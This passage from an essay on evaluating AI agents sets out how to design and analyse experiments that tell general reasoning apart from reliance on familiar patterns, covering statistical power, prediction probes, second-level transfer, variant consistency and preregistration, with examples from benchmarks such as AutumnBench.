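| People | 75% | 70% | 5 points |

New rules cost agents 10 points more than people, and this excess drop is the number that matters. The agents' retention ratio is 0.83 and the human one 0.93. It would be tempting to conclude that agents depend more on familiarity, but the excess combines four uncertain percentages. Its standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with new tasks, is

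$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.70 \times 0.30}{200}} \approx 0.058$$

or 5.8 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +21 points. The result is therefore inconclusive, because it is compatible with no excess at all and with a very large one.

An experiment of this size would detect a true excess of 10 points only about 40% of the time. To raise this chance, called the power, to the customary 80%, each cell needs

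$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.675}{0.10^2} \approx 530$$

tasks, where 0.675 is the sum in the numerator of the standard error. Giving agents and people the same tasks usually lowers the requirement somewhat, since both tend to fail on the same hard ones.

Running each task several times is no substitute for adding more tasks. If an agent tries 40 tasks five times each, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 attempts carry as much information as about 67 independent tasks. The standard error would be about 10 points, as large as the effect. The same problem arises if all 200 new tasks use the turntable, because they might share a quirk that makes them unusually easy or hard for agents. The researchers need many sets of rules with a few tasks from each.

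Showing that agents don't have an excess drop takes even more work. If agents and people both lose five points, a study would need about 2,100 tasks per cell to have 80% power to rule out a difference between their drops of more than five points in either direction. A small study that finds no significant difference is therefore not evidence that agents reason generally.

### Asking for a prediction first

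Success rates can't show whether an agent knows the rules or stumbled on a good sequence of actions. An experiment could test this directly by stopping the agent before it acts and asking it what will happen. On the turntable, the question would be which way the trays will move after a coat of paint. An agent that treats it as an ordinary turntable will get this wrong.

Warrier and colleagues built a benchmark, AutumnBench, that separates learning about a world from using that knowledge. Players first explore one of 43 small grid worlds for as long as they like, with no goal or score. They then take one of three tests: choosing which of six pictures completes a partly hidden scene, noticing when a rule changes, or rearranging part of the grid to match a given pattern. Human players beat all five models on every kind of test.

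Those models date from 2025, so the gap is weak evidence about current agents. The study also recorded how players explored. People restarted every world at least once and often repeated similar actions afterwards, as someone checking a hypothesis would. Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted 31 of the 43 worlds. Some models also identified contradictions between the test and the rules they had inferred, but still based their answers on those rules.

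Asking an agent to predict what will happen may itself prompt it to think about the rules. In the crossed experiment, researchers should therefore ask for predictions in only half of the attempts and compare success in the two halves. They should also ask at moments when the familiar rule and the true rule lead to different outcomes, because both kinds of agent will predict correctly when the outcomes are the same.

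### A second level

An agent that has learned the rules should be able to use them again. After the first turntable problem, researchers could give it a second one with eight trays and a different goal. A memorised sequence of actions would no longer work, but knowing how the reversing table behaves would still help. The reshuffled games in Learn2Play Bench and the later levels in ARC-AGI-3 test something similar.

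Improvement on the second level is hard to interpret without a comparison, because agents may just be getting used to the format. A second group should therefore play an unrelated first level. If this group needs 30 actions on the second turntable and the first group needs 12, knowing the rules saved 18 actions, or 60%. People should play under the same two conditions, since nobody knows how large a saving to expect from a good reasoner.

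The second level could also change a single rule, so that the table reverses only after every second coat of paint. An agent with a model of the turntable would have to revise only one part of it, while an agent that had only learned a successful routine would have to find a new one and should need almost as many actions as a newcomer.

### Getting every variant right

Another test is to make small changes to a task. An agent that works from the rules should solve every variant, while one that relies on resemblance may fail on those that look less like problems it knows.

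*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency in November 2026 with 544 easy questions, grouped in families of four. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions.

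Occasional slips could produce most of the drop, even though it looks like evidence of fragile knowledge. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right only $0.97^4 \approx 89\%$ of the time. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and misreading a picture is a different weakness from failing to work out a rule. The researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the scores overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general.

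Researchers would have to run every variant many times to separate random slips from dependence on familiar forms. Random slips would spread evenly across a family of variants. If an agent always solves three variants and always fails the fourth, something about the fourth is responsible, and researchers can check whether it is the variant least like anything in the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested single questions without tools, so researchers would still have to run this experiment with agents on long tasks.

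### What these tests can't settle

All of these tests lose value once they are public. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* calls the novelty of a game "ephemeral", because players soon get used to how it works, and recommends a process that keeps generating new games. But games from the same generator share patterns, which a model could learn by practising on them, as with the ARC puzzles. The safest course is to use each set of rules for one round of testing, publish it afterwards, and have different people design the next set.

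A deeper problem is that a navigator with broad enough methods would also pass these experiments. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* concedes that a system with massive capacity might adapt by generalising patterns from varied training data, without any structured model of its environment, and leaves open how far this could go. If such a system explored the turntable efficiently, predicted its reversals and applied the rule to the second level, its behaviour would match every row of the right-hand column in the first table. The experiments can find the range of problems over which agents don't depend on familiarity. If that range includes every unfamiliar problem people can solve, the two accounts predict the same behaviour, and only evidence from inside the model could separate them.

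### Why the predictions have to come first

Both sides can explain almost any result after the fact. If agents do badly on the turntable, a defender of general reasoning can say the new rules were harder than they looked. If agents do well, a sceptic can point to some puzzle with rotating parts and say the turntable was familiar. Researchers can prevent this by registering their predictions before they collect any results, which means depositing them in a dated document that nobody can change.

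In the invented results above, whether the excess drop was significant depends on the scale used to measure it. In percentage points, it was not significant, with a p-value of about 0.09. But many researchers compare odds instead, as Fascendini and colleagues did. The agents' odds of success fell from 9:1 to 3:1, a factor of 3, while the human odds fell by a factor of only about 1.3. On this scale, the same 800 results give a p-value of about 0.02, which is significant by most journals' standards. Both scales are legitimate, so a researcher who chose between them after seeing the data could report whichever conclusion they preferred.

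Researchers can still change a registered plan, but readers can see what changed. Fascendini's team had planned to accept only one answer per riddle, then found that some riddles had other logically valid answers. They reported the change and showed that their findings held under both ways of scoring. Debnath and colleagues fixed in advance how clearly their own method for estimating difficulty had to beat simpler ones, and they reported that it fell far short.

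For the crossed experiment, the document should name the models, the harness, the scale, the number of tasks and the rules for excluding participants. It should also rank the rule sets by familiarity, since people would most want to revise that ranking later. Ideally, a supporter of each account would sign the document and state which result would change their mind. A supporter of the navigation account might accept an excess drop reliably below five points as evidence against it, and a supporter of general reasoning might accept one reliably above ten as evidence for the navigation account.
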